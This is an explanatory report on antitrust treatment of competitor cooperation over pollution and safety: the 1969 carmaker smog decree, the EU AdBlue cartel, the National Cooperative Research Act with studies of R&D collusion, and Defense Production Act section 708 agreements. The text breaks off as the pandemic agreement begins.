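New York City appealed. In *City of New York v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed Curtis's judgment in a single sentence, without giving reasons. The Court upheld the settlement but did not decide whether rivals may cooperate on safety.

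The settlement looks better in hindsight than it did to the objectors. Their own suits failed to win an order to clean up older cars, and in 1976 a federal appeals court agreed with Real that antitrust law offered no such remedy. If the government had gone to trial and lost, there might have been no antitrust remedy at all. But the settlement left later companies without a ruling on which parts of the programme were illegal.

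### How the decree was loosened

In October 1978, as the first ten years neared their end, the government asked to extend both temporary bans for another ten. According to *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States* (Anderson, 1981), the government reasoned that buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car, so a carmaker had little to gain by selling one. But it could gain by inventing a better emissions control and persuading regulators to require a standard that its rivals could meet only by buying licences from it.

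That incentive depended on each company not knowing how far the others had got. If the companies exchanged confidential information, none would need to move faster than the industry "laggard". If they also agreed on what to tell regulators, officials might never learn that one company could do better.

An appendix to the 1982 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California lists the technical reports that the companies exchanged through the association in the two years before the decree. On 17 December 1968, less than a month before the government sued, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and International Harvester each gave an association panel a paper on emission controls for the 1970 models, which would not go on sale until the following autumn. A company that learned its rivals' plans so early could match them without explicitly promising to.

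Curtis first granted the extension, but Ford asked him to reconsider, and in July 1979 he reversed himself. He reasoned that fuel economy had become as urgent as clean air, that the two goals sometimes conflicted, and that meeting both would take cooperation. He also noted that the government was encouraging carmakers to work together. President Carter had announced a joint research initiative, and the Justice Department had let General Motors supply Chrysler with two prototype emission systems and engineers to advise on them. Ford complained that such deals among its rivals put it at a disadvantage.

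The appeals court sent the case back in April 1981. Judge Anderson, writing for the court, took no position on the government's theory of competition. He said Curtis should have asked what the parties meant in 1969 when they allowed for an extension, instead of relying on his own broad view of the public interest.

By then the Reagan administration had taken office, and on 3 August 1981 the Justice Department and the companies agreed to let the two bans lapse. The court approved. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the parties had skipped the public procedure required by the Antitrust Procedures and Penalties Act. The Act required the Department to publish a competitive impact statement explaining the change and its alternatives, and to invite comments. In *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States*, Curtis (1981) let the group join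 the case and cancelled the August agreement on 17 November. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, he also ordered the companies to describe their contacts with federal officials about relaxing the decree.

Despite the public procedure, the court dropped both bans a year later, in a modified judgment entered on 19 November 1982. The judgment also set an end date for the prohibitions that had been permanent.

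| Subject | 1969 decree | 1982 judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiring to hold back pollution controls | Banned | Banned |
| Agreeing on installation dates | Banned | Banned |
| Exchanging confidential technical information | Banned for ten years, with a possible extension | No specific ban; otherwise lawful joint research allowed |
| Joint statements to regulators | Mostly banned for ten years, with a possible extension | Allowed |
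| Agreeing not to file individual statements | Banned | Banned |
| Cross-licensing future patents, or valuing outsiders' patents jointly | Banned | Allowed if otherwise lawful, but the companies had to send the agreement to the Justice Department |
| Expiry of the remaining terms | None | November 1987 |

The new judgment gave the companies more freedom on research than on anything else, and the least on timing. A joint laboratory still could not decide when its members would sell what it developed. Companies could also still be sued over an agreement they had sent to the Justice Department. When the judgment expired in 1987, the carmakers returned to ordinary antitrust law, which still applied to agreements on installation dates.

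### Did the decree produce cleaner cars?

American cars became much cleaner in the decade after the decree, but nobody can say with confidence how much the decree contributed, because Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 only 14 months later. The Act required cuts of about 90 per cent in the main exhaust pollutants by the mid-1970s.

The decree and the Act affected the same large carmakers at almost the same time, so no comparison group faced only one of them. Their effects also depended on each other. On the government's theory, a carmaker profited from a breakthrough only if regulators responded with a stricter standard, and the Act gave regulators much more power to do that. The ban on joint timing probably mattered less once the law set deadlines, because the companies had less left to decide. The restriction on joint statements may have mattered more, because the deadlines could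 move if officials believed that the technology was not ready. Carmakers typically oppose exhaust standards as too costly or technically infeasible, according to a report from the California Air Resources Board. In April 1973 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency postponed the 1975 limits by a year. *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a hearing record from the Senate Committee on Public Works, shows how quickly senators took up the issue.

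There is some evidence that competition revived. In the lawsuits before Real, the states and cities conceded that carmakers were now "competing like crazy" on pollution controls. The concession is more credible because it hurt their own case, but they did not have to show why the companies were competing. In a 1977 debate in the Congressional Record, a Senate speaker listed models from all four carmakers that had already met hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits proposed for 1979. These cars were built for California, which had its own stricter standards, so they are at least as much evidence that regulation worked as that the decree did.

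One weak piece of evidence on the other side comes from the years after the decree. In *Smelly Business*, a column from about 1999, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader quoted a New York Times report in which some car executives described a long-standing "gentleman's agreement" in Detroit not to compete on environmental issues. Ford had recently annoyed its rivals by breaking the agreement and going beyond federal requirements. Nader linked such behaviour to the 1981 decision not to renew the decree, but he left out Curtis's order, which cancelled that decision, and the 1982 judgment, which kept the ban on joint timing for five more years. The executives were unnamed, and the quoted passage does not say when the agreement began. If it existed, it was the kind of agreement the decree had targeted.

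### Agreements to do more, and agreements to do no more

An agreement to pollute less can also prompt an antitrust investigation. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet stricter emission and fuel-economy rules than the federal government was planning. The Justice Department investigated whether the deal broke antitrust law, and dropped the case in early 2020, according to The Truth About Cars' *Gas War* (2020). The site said the investigation looked like retaliation by the Trump administration, which opposed California's rules. The case never reached a court, so it did not settle whether carmakers may jointly promise to meet standards stricter than the federal ones.

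The European case concerned the opposite kind of agreement. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had colluded on cleaning diesel exhaust between 2009 and 2014. Their engineers had met regularly to discuss selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. The Commission accepted that companies may cooperate on such technology. It objected because these companies had also agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and had reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use.

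Together, those details can limit how clean a car is. A car with a 16-litre tank that must travel 16,000 kilometres between refills can use an average of only one litre per 1,000 kilometres, even if a higher dose would remove more pollution. A company that wanted to remove more pollution than the law required would need a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Because of the agreement, each carmaker knew that its rivals were unlikely to offer either and make its own cars look dirty by comparison.

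EU law expressly prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit technical development, so the Commission did not have to show that the cars broke emission limits. It found that these companies had the technology to do better than the legal minimum but had avoided competing to do so. This was its first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, without any price-fixing or division of markets. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent for that reason.

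The fines still came to €875 million, of which Volkswagen owed about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All the companies admitted their part to settle, whereas the American carmakers had admitted nothing in 1969. The European case is therefore firmer evidence of what was illegal, though it also ended without a contested court judgment.

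The Commission also gave the companies guidance on cooperation that raised no competition concerns. They could standardise the filler neck so that any AdBlue pump would fit any car, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose.

Both cases distinguish between sharing knowledge and agreeing how to use it. The American decree dealt mainly with how soon a company would install emissions controls, and the European decision with how thoroughly its cars would clean their exhaust. Information about a rival's plans is harder to classify because it can help companies coordinate without an agreement. The 1969 decree therefore treated unpublished company policy as confidential but let companies share basic research, and the Commission objected to German carmakers exchanging sensitive information about AdBlue tanks and refill distances. Under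 the Commission's guidance, the carmakers could write the dosing software together, but each had to decide for itself how much AdBlue its cars would use.

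## Have research ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research Act sped up research or weakened competition?

The Act has probably encouraged some joint research, but nobody has shown that it sped up research overall. There is better evidence that some registered ventures weakened competition, especially where many direct rivals belonged to the same ventures. That evidence is indirect because it comes from patterns in membership and sales rather than proven agreements.

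### Why Congress acted

In the early 1980s, American companies were losing ground to foreign competitors. The United States lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980, according to a law-journal comment, *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (Wright, 1986). Members of Congress pointed above all to Japan, whose trade ministry organised joint research among rival companies, helped pay for it and could exempt it from the country's antimonopoly law. A Commerce Department official told the Senate that no major company's lawyer would let the chief executive risk treble damages and criminal penalties for a joint research project.

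There was little evidence that legal uncertainty was holding back useful research ventures. Justice Department officials testified that it was, but they could not name a venture that companies had abandoned for that reason. The best example of this uncertainty discouraging companies was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company in Texas with more than twenty corporate owners, including Boeing and Kodak. A well-known plaintiffs' law firm threatened to sue each of the owners, and MCC's founders reported that many companies had hesitated to join. But MCC went ahead, with $600 million from its shareholders. The Justice Department had already said in 1982 that it would not challenge the company's formation.

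Some law professors thought Congress had misidentified the problem. Joseph Brodley told the Senate that the difficulty of running a joint venture discouraged businesses more than antitrust law did. Partners may disagree about what to study, and if they own equal shares, neither can break a deadlock. Congress largely ignored these objections. The House passed its version of the bill 417 to 0, the Senate passed its own 97 to 0, and President Reagan signed the final Act on 11 October 1984.

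### What the Act protects

The *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* covers joint work on theory, experiments, basic engineering techniques and prototypes, as well as the exchange of research information. Companies may run a laboratory together, patent what they find and license the patents. The Act is not limited to particular industries or technologies, so it could in principle cover joint research by AI developers.

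A court must judge such a venture under the rule of reason in both federal and state antitrust cases, whether or not the companies have told the government about it. But the court considers only "relevant factors affecting competition". Wright cites the engineers' case of 1978, which suggests that a venture cannot defend a loss of competition by showing that its products became safer.

Companies that notify the government pay single rather than treble damages if they lose an antitrust suit. They also owe interest, normally from the date of the injury, which can reduce the savings if the case takes years. On a proven loss of $10 million, six years' interest at 5 per cent comes to a little over $3 million. The companies would then owe about $13 million, compared with $30 million under the ordinary rule, plus the winner's legal costs in either case.

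The rule on attorneys' fees discourages weak suits. A plaintiff who wins recovers a reasonable fee, as in other antitrust cases, but one who loses must pay the venture's fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. Those fees could be high, because a venture has several members and each may have its own lawyers. The House had first wanted the loser to pay routinely, but Congress decided that this would deter people with honest claims.

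The 1984 Act excluded three kinds of conduct from its definition of a research venture:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the research reasonably requires it;
- any agreement that restricts, requires or otherwise involves what a member makes or sells, apart from patents, trade secrets and similar information that the venture itself produces;
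- any agreement about inventions made outside the venture, or about a member's other research, unless the venture needs it to stop someone misusing its confidential information or results.

With these exclusions, the Act would have covered only part of the carmakers' smog programme. The joint work on a standard driving cycle for testing exhaust fits the definition of research, but the understanding about common installation dates does not, because it concerned what each company would sell and when. The 1955 cross-licence would also have fallen largely outside the Act, since it covered patents that each company had obtained on its own. Ordinary antitrust law applies to excluded agreements, which may still be legal.

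The second exclusion applies to agreements "requiring" production as well as those restricting it, so the Act does not cover a promise by every member to install a safety device by next year, or a promise to wait. The congressional report on the final bill was much harsher about delay, describing an agreement to slow innovation, or to discourage members from using a venture's results, as highly anticompetitive. Wright cites the smog case as a precedent.

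In 1993, Congress extended the Act's protections to joint production, such as a shared factory, and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A production venture qualifies for single damages only if its main facilities are in the United States and the companies that control it are American or come from countries that treat American companies equally well. The Act still excluded agreements about what members produce outside the venture.

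In 2004 Congress extended the Act to standards bodies, the organisations that write technical specifications such as the dimensions of a plug or the method for a fire test. A body that notifies the government can limit its liability to single rather than treble damages, and courts judge its standard-setting under the rule of reason. The limit generally does not cover the competing companies whose employees help to write the standard, so they could still owe treble damages if they used a safety standard to shut out a rival.

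Europe removed more of the legal risk than the American Act did, but for fewer companies. From March 1985, a European Community regulation fully exempted many joint research agreements from Community competition law. The exemption did not apply if competing manufacturers in the venture together made more than 20 per cent of the products that the research might improve or replace. The American Act has no such limit. When the European Commission revised its rules in 2010, it continued to allow for research agreements and to prohibit agreements to fix prices or limit production, according to *Is R&D cooperation a steppingstone to collusion?* (Belleflamme, 2013).

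### How a filing works

Suppose three battery makers sign a written agreement on 1 March to study why their batteries catch fire. They have 90 days, until 30 May, to notify the Justice Department and the FTC. The notice must name the companies and describe the venture's nature and objectives. The description can be as short as a sentence or two, although Congress warned that a completely uninformative one would not count.

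The agencies then have 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The companies see the notice first and can withdraw the filing at any time before the notice is published. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or after the 30 days if the agencies are late. Everything else in the filing stays confidential. If a fourth battery maker joins on 1 September, the venture must report the change by 30 November or all of its members lose the protection.

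No one approves the venture. The agencies only process the paperwork, and either can still sue. A customer can sue too, and the court will check whether the disputed conduct matches the filing. Suppose the battery makers agreed at a research meeting that none would sell a safer battery until all could. That agreement would fall outside both the filing and the Act's definition of a joint venture. A customer who proved a loss from it could collect treble damages, and the court might treat the agreement as per se illegal.

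Companies that want more reassurance can also ask for a business review letter. The only four American makers of centrifugal pumps obtained one in 1985 for a $6 million project on pump reliability. They took three precautions that the Act does not require. They hired an independent contractor to run the research, appointed directors who had no responsibility for prices or marketing, and agreed to keep records of every meeting and telephone call.

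### How many ventures registered, and did any work on safety?

By the end of January 1986, 32 ventures had filed. Most worked in traditional fields such as steel, cement and truck transmissions, and 15 appeared to be older than the Act. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) puts the total by 1999 at 785 ventures, with 5,755 business participants.

The growth in filings is weak evidence that the Act caused more research. A company may file for a project it would have started anyway, because filing is cheap and the protection is useful. Joint research was also becoming more popular for other reasons. Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, notes that managers had grown more willing to look for technology outside their own companies, and that the government was promoting partnerships with industry and universities. In an early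 survey that Wright cites, 85 per cent of the economists who replied expected the Act to increase joint research, but the most common prediction was a negligible increase.

The registry is also a poor record of results. Ventures must report new members, but they do not have to report what they discovered, how much they spent or when they closed. The best evidence on safety and pollution therefore comes from individual projects.

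One of the clearest examples is the Auto/Oil Air Quality Improvement Research Program, which the three large American carmakers and 14 oil companies began in 1989 to find out how the composition of petrol affects pollution. They ran the same cars on different fuels and measured the exhaust. In one experiment on recent models, cutting the sulphur in petrol from about 450 to 50 parts per million reduced hydrocarbons by roughly 16 per cent, carbon monoxide by 13 per cent and nitrogen oxides by 9 per cent. Sulphur interferes with catalytic converters, so cleaner fuel helped cars already on the road. The companies published their findings, and regulators used them when writing rules for cleaner petrol.

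This project needed both industries because neither carmakers nor oil companies could solve the whole problem alone. They also had a commercial motive. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush had proposed a programme for cars that ran on alternative fuels such as methanol, and evidence that petrol could be made cleaner helped to defend the existing market.

A second example involves **crash-test dummies**. In 1992 Ford, General Motors and Chrysler set up the United States Council for Automotive Research to coordinate the kind of joint projects that the Act protects. In the mid-1990s, its Occupant Safety Research Partnership and a dummy manufacturer developed SID-IIs, a side-impact test dummy the size of a small woman or a young teenager. An insurers' institute that publishes crash ratings began using it in 2003, and federal regulators later adopted it for their side-impact standard.

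Both projects produced better measurements, and neither depended on an agreement about when to sell a safer product. Once the dummy existed, a carmaker could compete for a better crash rating, and a regulator could write a stricter test. Without a comparison, nobody knows whether one company or a government laboratory would have produced the same results sooner or later without the venture.

### When should joint research increase research?

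The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin set out the standard theory in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In their model, two companies make the same product. Each first decides how much research to do, then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit, but some of the benefit leaks to the rival for free.

The result depends on four quantities. The slope of demand, b, is how far the price falls when the companies sell one more unit. The cost of research, g, determines how quickly research becomes more expensive as a company does more of it. The market margin, M, is the highest price any buyer would pay minus the original cost of making a unit. Finally, s is the share of each company's findings that leaks to its rival.

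If each company chooses its research alone, the amount that each one does is:

M(2 − s) / (4.5bg − (2 − s)(1 + s))

If they choose their research jointly, but still compete when they sell the product, each one does:

M(1 + s) / (4.5bg − (1 + s)²)

The two formulas differ only where 1 + s replaces 2 − s. When a company does more research, its own output rises in proportion to 2 − s, because its costs fall by more than its rival's. The rival's output changes in proportion to 2s − 1. A company acting alone considers only its own output, while companies that choose together consider both effects, which add up to 1 + s.

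The sign of 2s − 1 therefore determines whether cooperation helps. If more than half of the findings leak, one company's research makes the other better off. A company acting alone ignores that benefit and does less research than would be best for the pair, so cooperation leads both to do more. If less than half of the findings leak, research mainly takes sales from the rival. Companies that choose together take those lost sales into account, so both do less.

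This example uses M = 10, b = 1 and g = 2. The last two columns give the total number of units the companies sell. More units mean a lower price.

| Share that leaks (s) | Research per company, alone | Research per company, jointly chosen | Units sold, research alone | Units sold, research jointly chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 8.77 | 10.42 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
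| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 8.77 | 7.94 |

At high leakage, cooperation raises research by almost four-fifths and customers benefit. At low leakage, it cuts research by about two-fifths and customers lose.

These results assume that the companies keep competing for customers. If they also agree on how much to sell, customers can lose even when research increases. With 80 per cent leakage, two companies that did this would each do 3.78 units of research, the most of any case here, but they would sell only 8.40 units of the product, fewer than if they did not cooperate at all.

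The model covers research that cuts a company's costs, so the company benefits as soon as the research succeeds. Safety research may instead lead to a product that costs more to make. If buyers will not pay the difference and no law requires the safer product, companies have little reason to do the research or use its results, even if they share the expense.

But companies that decide together how much research to do should still do more when one company's success helps the other, and less when it hurts the other. Safety research can help a rival even if none of the findings leak, because an accident at one company can frighten customers away from the whole industry. Suppose a study that would prevent such an accident costs $20 million, and is worth $15 million to the company that does it and $10 million to its rival. Neither company would pay for the study alone, but together they would,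 because it is worth $25 million to the pair.

Now suppose that the study would lead to a safer product that attracts customers or persuades a regulator to tighten the rules. It is worth $25 million to the company that does it, but costs the rival $15 million in lost sales or new equipment. The first company would go ahead alone. If the two decide together, they drop the study, because it is worth only $10 million to them combined. This second case resembles the government's theory about the carmakers, in which a breakthrough by one company could lead regulators to require all of them to match it.

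### What happened to research and competition

The three studies with the most useful numbers on ventures registered under the Act examine research spending, decisions to join ventures and market shares, but not safety. Their data would not distinguish a venture that prevented many deaths from one that prevented none if the members' spending and sales were the same.

#### Research spending at SEMATECH

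Fourteen American chipmakers formed the SEMATECH consortium in 1987 to improve how they manufactured semiconductors. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), compared the research spending of members with that of other American chip companies, before and after SEMATECH began. They estimated that membership reduced the companies' total research spending by about $300 million a year, or around 9 per cent.

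Irwin and Klenow compared two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. Research spending should have risen if the consortium committed them to research that would otherwise leak to rivals for free, and fallen if it let them share results instead of repeating each other's experiments. They concluded that the evidence supported sharing. Members may therefore have learned as much for less money. The finding also weakens the case for the subsidy, since companies that save money by sharing have a reason to do it without government help.

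A less favourable explanation is that the members tried less hard once they no longer had to outdo each other. Spending data cannot separate this from the effect of sharing research, because they do not measure what the research produced. The members may also have differed from the other companies in ways that the comparison missed. They were mostly large and established, while many of the outsiders were young and growing fast. In any case, the study does not show that SEMATECH increased the amount of research.

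#### Decisions to join ventures

Sovinsky looked for collusion by studying changes to the Justice Department's leniency programme, under which the first company to confess to a cartel can escape criminal charges. In 1993 the Department made this immunity automatic if no investigation had begun, and protected the company's executives and employees as well. In 1994 it let individuals confess on their own behalf. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

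The reform made secret price-fixing riskier, because any participant might now confess first, but it did not change the scientific value of a joint laboratory. Companies should therefore have kept joining ventures at about the same rate unless some had also valued the meetings as a way to collude, in which case those companies should have joined fewer.

Sovinsky used data on ventures formed from 1986 to 2001 and on companies listed on American stock markets. For each company and year, she estimated the probability that the company would join each venture open to it, controlling for factors such as company size, research spending and the state of the economy. After the reform, that probability fell by an average of 41 per cent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 per cent among telecommunications companies and 33 per cent among oil refiners.

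These are large falls from a small base. In the broadest computer market that she studied, a company's chance of joining any given venture in a given year was only about 1 per cent, and it fell by about 0.3 percentage points. The proportional fall was greatest among makers of memory chips and microprocessors, at 57 to 90 per cent. Four memory-chip makers, Samsung, Hynix, Elpida and Infineon, later pleaded guilty to fixing prices and paid more than $732 million in fines, while a fifth, Micron, avoided a criminal fine by confessing. The companies had taken part in various research ventures, though that does not prove that they used them to fix prices.

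Two other results support the collusion theory. When Sovinsky reran the analysis as if the reform had happened in a different year, the decline largely disappeared. In most of the markets, the reform had more effect on ventures whose members held a larger share of the market, and these ventures would have been the most useful for collusion. The 1993 extension of the Act to joint production cannot explain the decline, because it should have encouraged companies to join.

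There are innocent explanations, however. The internet boom began at about the same time, and telecommunications companies were reorganising as their regulation changed. Sovinsky acknowledges that she could not fully separate the effects of these events from those of the reform. Larger fines might also have led honest companies to avoid even lawful ventures, in case someone misinterpreted them. The largest criminal antitrust fine before 1995 was $6 million, and the average after 1996 was higher than that.

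The headline percentages probably overstate the typical effect too, because the averages for telecommunications and oil include only statistically significant estimates, which tend to be larger. The results for oil were also less reliable. When Sovinsky combined companies from all industries, the fall was only 1.5 to 4 per cent. The study therefore gives some reason to suspect collusion in particular concentrated industries, but little reason to suspect it in most registered ventures.

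Sovinsky also found that the reform had no significant effect on research spending or the number of patents. She needed this result to show that the reform had not affected research directly. It is also weak evidence that the ventures companies stopped joining had not contributed much research, but so few companies joined any one venture that a modest loss of research would have been hard to detect.

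#### Market shares

Duso and colleagues used a different test, which looks at how a company's sales change after it joins a venture. If the venture cuts its members' costs, they can charge less and take customers from companies outside it. If the members collude, they sell less to raise the price, and outsiders gain some of the lost customers. A fall in the members' market share therefore suggests any collusion has outweighed any gain in efficiency.

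The test used ventures registered from 1985 to 1999 and sales data from 1986 to 1999. On average, joining a venture had no significant effect on market share. But companies whose ventures included none of their direct competitors gained about 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years, which suggests that the research made them more efficient. Companies whose ventures included direct competitors showed no significant change overall.

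The effect on market share depended on the size of a company's network. Many companies belonged to several ventures at once, so Duso and colleagues counted all the competitors each company met across its ventures. Companies in the largest quarter of these networks lost about 2.8 percentage points of market share. Those in medium-sized networks lost about 0.9 points, though this result was only weakly significant, and those in small networks lost none. Duso and colleagues estimated that networks became a problem when they included about 18 per cent of a company's direct competitors. The journal version, *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), kept the finding about large networks.

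Government officials who read research venture filings one at a time can underestimate how much contact a company has with its competitors. In 1999 the oil company Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors (29 per cent) through research ventures, but never more than five in a single venture. No single filing would have shown contact with more than about 16 per cent of them.

A large venture might also lose market share because it is badly run. Duso and colleagues tested this by looking at large networks of companies that did not compete with one another. Those companies gained market share, so size alone does not seem to explain the losses. But rivals may find it harder to work together than companies in different industries, because they have more to hide from each other.

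Companies may also have joined large networks because they were already in trouble. Congress passed the Act to help established American industries that were losing customers, and these companies might have kept losing them even without collusion. The study tried to correct for this by using each company's earlier sales, size and patents to predict whether it would join. That makes the explanation less likely, but it does not rule out that companies joined because they expected a decline that had not yet appeared in the data.

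Seldeslachts (2012), in *On the Stability of Research Joint Ventures*, found that large ventures in concentrated industries were more stable than others, and treated this as a sign of possible collusion. This evidence is similarly ambiguous, because long research projects with expensive equipment need stable membership, as cartels do, and firms in a concentrated industry may have few other partners to choose from.

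The market-share test has a further weakness when a venture includes a whole industry. It compares members with outsiders, and if every company joins, there are no outsiders to gain the customers that members lose. Prices could rise, or a better product could arrive years late, while each company's share stayed the same. The smog programme came close to this, since it included nearly every American carmaker.

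## How do Defense Production Act voluntary agreements work, and what have they delivered?

Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the federal government can bring competitors together in a voluntary agreement and give them a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under it. The procedure gives officials close control, but it is slow. During the COVID-19 pandemic, almost five months passed between the President's order and an agreement on medical supplies, and the first joint plan took until December 2020. Rivals could then share information they would normally have to keep from each other. Nobody has shown how many more masks or medicines reached hospitals because of the agreement.

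Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Its other main powers let the government have its orders filled first and help pay for new production. Officials can use those powers on one company at a time, while Section 708 is meant for problems that companies can solve better by coordinating.

### How an agreement takes effect

Suppose a storm destroys dozens of large electrical transformers, and the four companies that make them want to divide up the repairs. Section 708, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, sets out what must happen before they can do so with legal protection.

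The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds because the Act's definition of national defence includes energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a wrecked power grid would qualify.

The President can then delegate the job to a Senate-confirmed official, in this case probably the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching the manufacturers, and needs the Attorney General's approval to do so. If an event has damaged critical infrastructure, as the storm did, the President can remove the ten-day consultation by personally deciding that a specific agreement is necessary.

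The sponsoring department also needs rules on how it will develop and run such agreements. The Attorney General must approve the rules, and the department must publish them at least 30 days before they take effect. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already had rules when the pandemic began. The Energy Department wrote its own for a nuclear fuel agreement, in an interim rule called *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act*.

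The manufacturers work out the terms at meetings led by the sponsoring official or a deputy. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC chair take part. The sponsor must announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead, and the public can attend unless the subject is confidential. Outsiders, such as a power company that fears it will be last in line, can submit written comments. A word-for-word transcript goes to the Attorney General and the FTC.

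The draft has no legal effect until two officials approve it. The sponsor must certify in writing that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, must find that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved with a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement, and publish that finding. For example, if the manufacturers could finish the repairs by sharing a list of spare parts, the Attorney General should not approve an agreement under which they also share their prices.

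An approved agreement usually describes its purpose and membership. The companies then adopt a **plan of action**, a written method for carrying it out. The transformer agreement might provide for joint repairs, while the plan would specify how to decide which company goes to which substation. Every plan needs its own certification and finding from the Attorney General, so companies with an approved agreement may still have to wait before acting under it.

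Supervision continues once the work starts. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The companies must keep minutes and other records and make them available to the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC. The public can inspect whatever those officials obtain, except classified information, trade secrets and other protected material. The participants must also be reasonably representative of their industry, which makes it harder for two large companies to set up an agreement without their smaller rivals.

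The sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC chair. It expires after five years unless both officials renew it by repeating the certification and the finding.

A department that already has rules for these agreements must wait ten days before approaching companies and give seven days' notice of a meeting, so it could hold the first meeting within about three weeks. But the Act sets no deadline for officials to finish a draft agreement or for the Attorney General to decide on it.

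### What a company has to prove

The protection is an affirmative defence, so a company taken to court by a customer or prosecutor must prove that it followed section 708, the department's rules, and the agreement or plan. It must also show that its action was specified in the approved document or within its scope, and that the government authorised and actively supervised the arrangement.

Suppose the transformer plan assigns each manufacturer one region, and a power company in the north sues because it could get only one offer. Dividing up territories is normally per se illegal, but the claim should fail because the manufacturer can produce the plan, the transcripts and the official who attended the meetings. If two of the manufacturers later agreed by phone what to charge for a repair, they would have no defence, because the plan did not cover prices and no official supervised the call.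 The power company could then collect treble damages.

A plaintiff can also defeat the defence by showing that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), a legal briefing from Congress's nonpartisan research service, lists a lawful purpose among the things the company must show, but the statute puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. The statute's rule is better for the company, because the absence of a bad motive is hard to prove.

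The defence also covers companies while they are developing an agreement, before it is approved. Without this, the first meeting would be the riskiest, because competitors would be discussing joint action without an approved agreement. They must still follow the rules for such meetings.

The largest gap in the defence is in state law. It applies to state antitrust laws but probably not to state consumer-protection laws, according to the Congressional Research Service. Plaintiffs sometimes sue under both kinds of law over the same conduct. In a case about generic drugs, for example, a federal court let consumer-protection claims go ahead alongside antitrust claims that manufacturers had fixed prices. The Act's definition of antitrust law leaves out unfair or deceptive practices, though some commentators think the two kinds of law are similar enough for the defence to cover both.

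Section 708 gives companies a separate defence against claims for breach of contract. A manufacturer could use it if it missed a delivery mainly because it had sent its crews elsewhere under the emergency plan, but it would still have to do what it could to limit the customer's loss.

### From the Korean War to the sealift agreement

The original section 708 offered far broader protection, allowing the President to exempt from antitrust law anything a company did or refrained from doing at his request under a voluntary agreement. In the early 1950s small manufacturers used the section to form production pools. American oil companies used it in 1951 to coordinate shipments that replaced Iranian oil after Iran nationalised its oil industry.

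One Korean War agreement was, in antitrust terms, an output restriction. Under a programme that the Federal Reserve sponsored from 1951, banks, insurers and other lenders agreed to refuse loans that would add to inflation without helping the defence effort. An amendment of June 1952 barred any further approval of credit agreements, and Congress did not repeal that bar until 1969.

For part of this period the exemption also covered only agreements about military equipment that the Defense Department was buying. Congress removed that limit in 1969 as well, leaving a broad exemption with few conditions. In 1975 Congress replaced the exemption with a defence that companies had to raise in court, and added most of the present rules on meetings, transcripts and expiry. A Senate report said that companies needed some protection when they acted for the government, but that Congress should grant it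 only in narrow language.

The 1975 version required a company to have acted in good faith. In 1991 Congress replaced this with the present, more specific test, in which the company carries the burden of proof and the government must have actively supervised the work. The change reduced the risk that a company could excuse a private deal by citing a patriotic motive.

In 2009, Congress extended the life of an agreement from two years to five and broadened its permitted purpose. Agreements now only have to "help provide for the national defense", whereas before they had to do so by developing preparedness programmes and expanding production capacity and supply. The government has still used the section mainly to increase supply.

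The best-known standing agreement is the **Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement**, which the Maritime Administration has sponsored since the 1990s. American shipping companies commit ships, containers and port equipment that the military can call on in stages as a crisis grows. In return, they get priority for the Defense Department's peacetime cargo contracts. The companies and the military can plan together how to move a large force overseas, even though the companies otherwise compete for the same cargo.

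The sealift agreement has two advantages that the pandemic agreement lacked. Officials approve it long before anyone needs it, which avoids much of the delay under section 708. Companies also provide something that both sides can easily define and check, such as a ship of a certain size within a certain number of days.

### The pandemic agreement

President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. On 27 March he signed Executive Order 13911, which allowed the secretaries of health and homeland security to set up voluntary agreements on medical supplies. The homeland security secretary passed the authority to FEMA.

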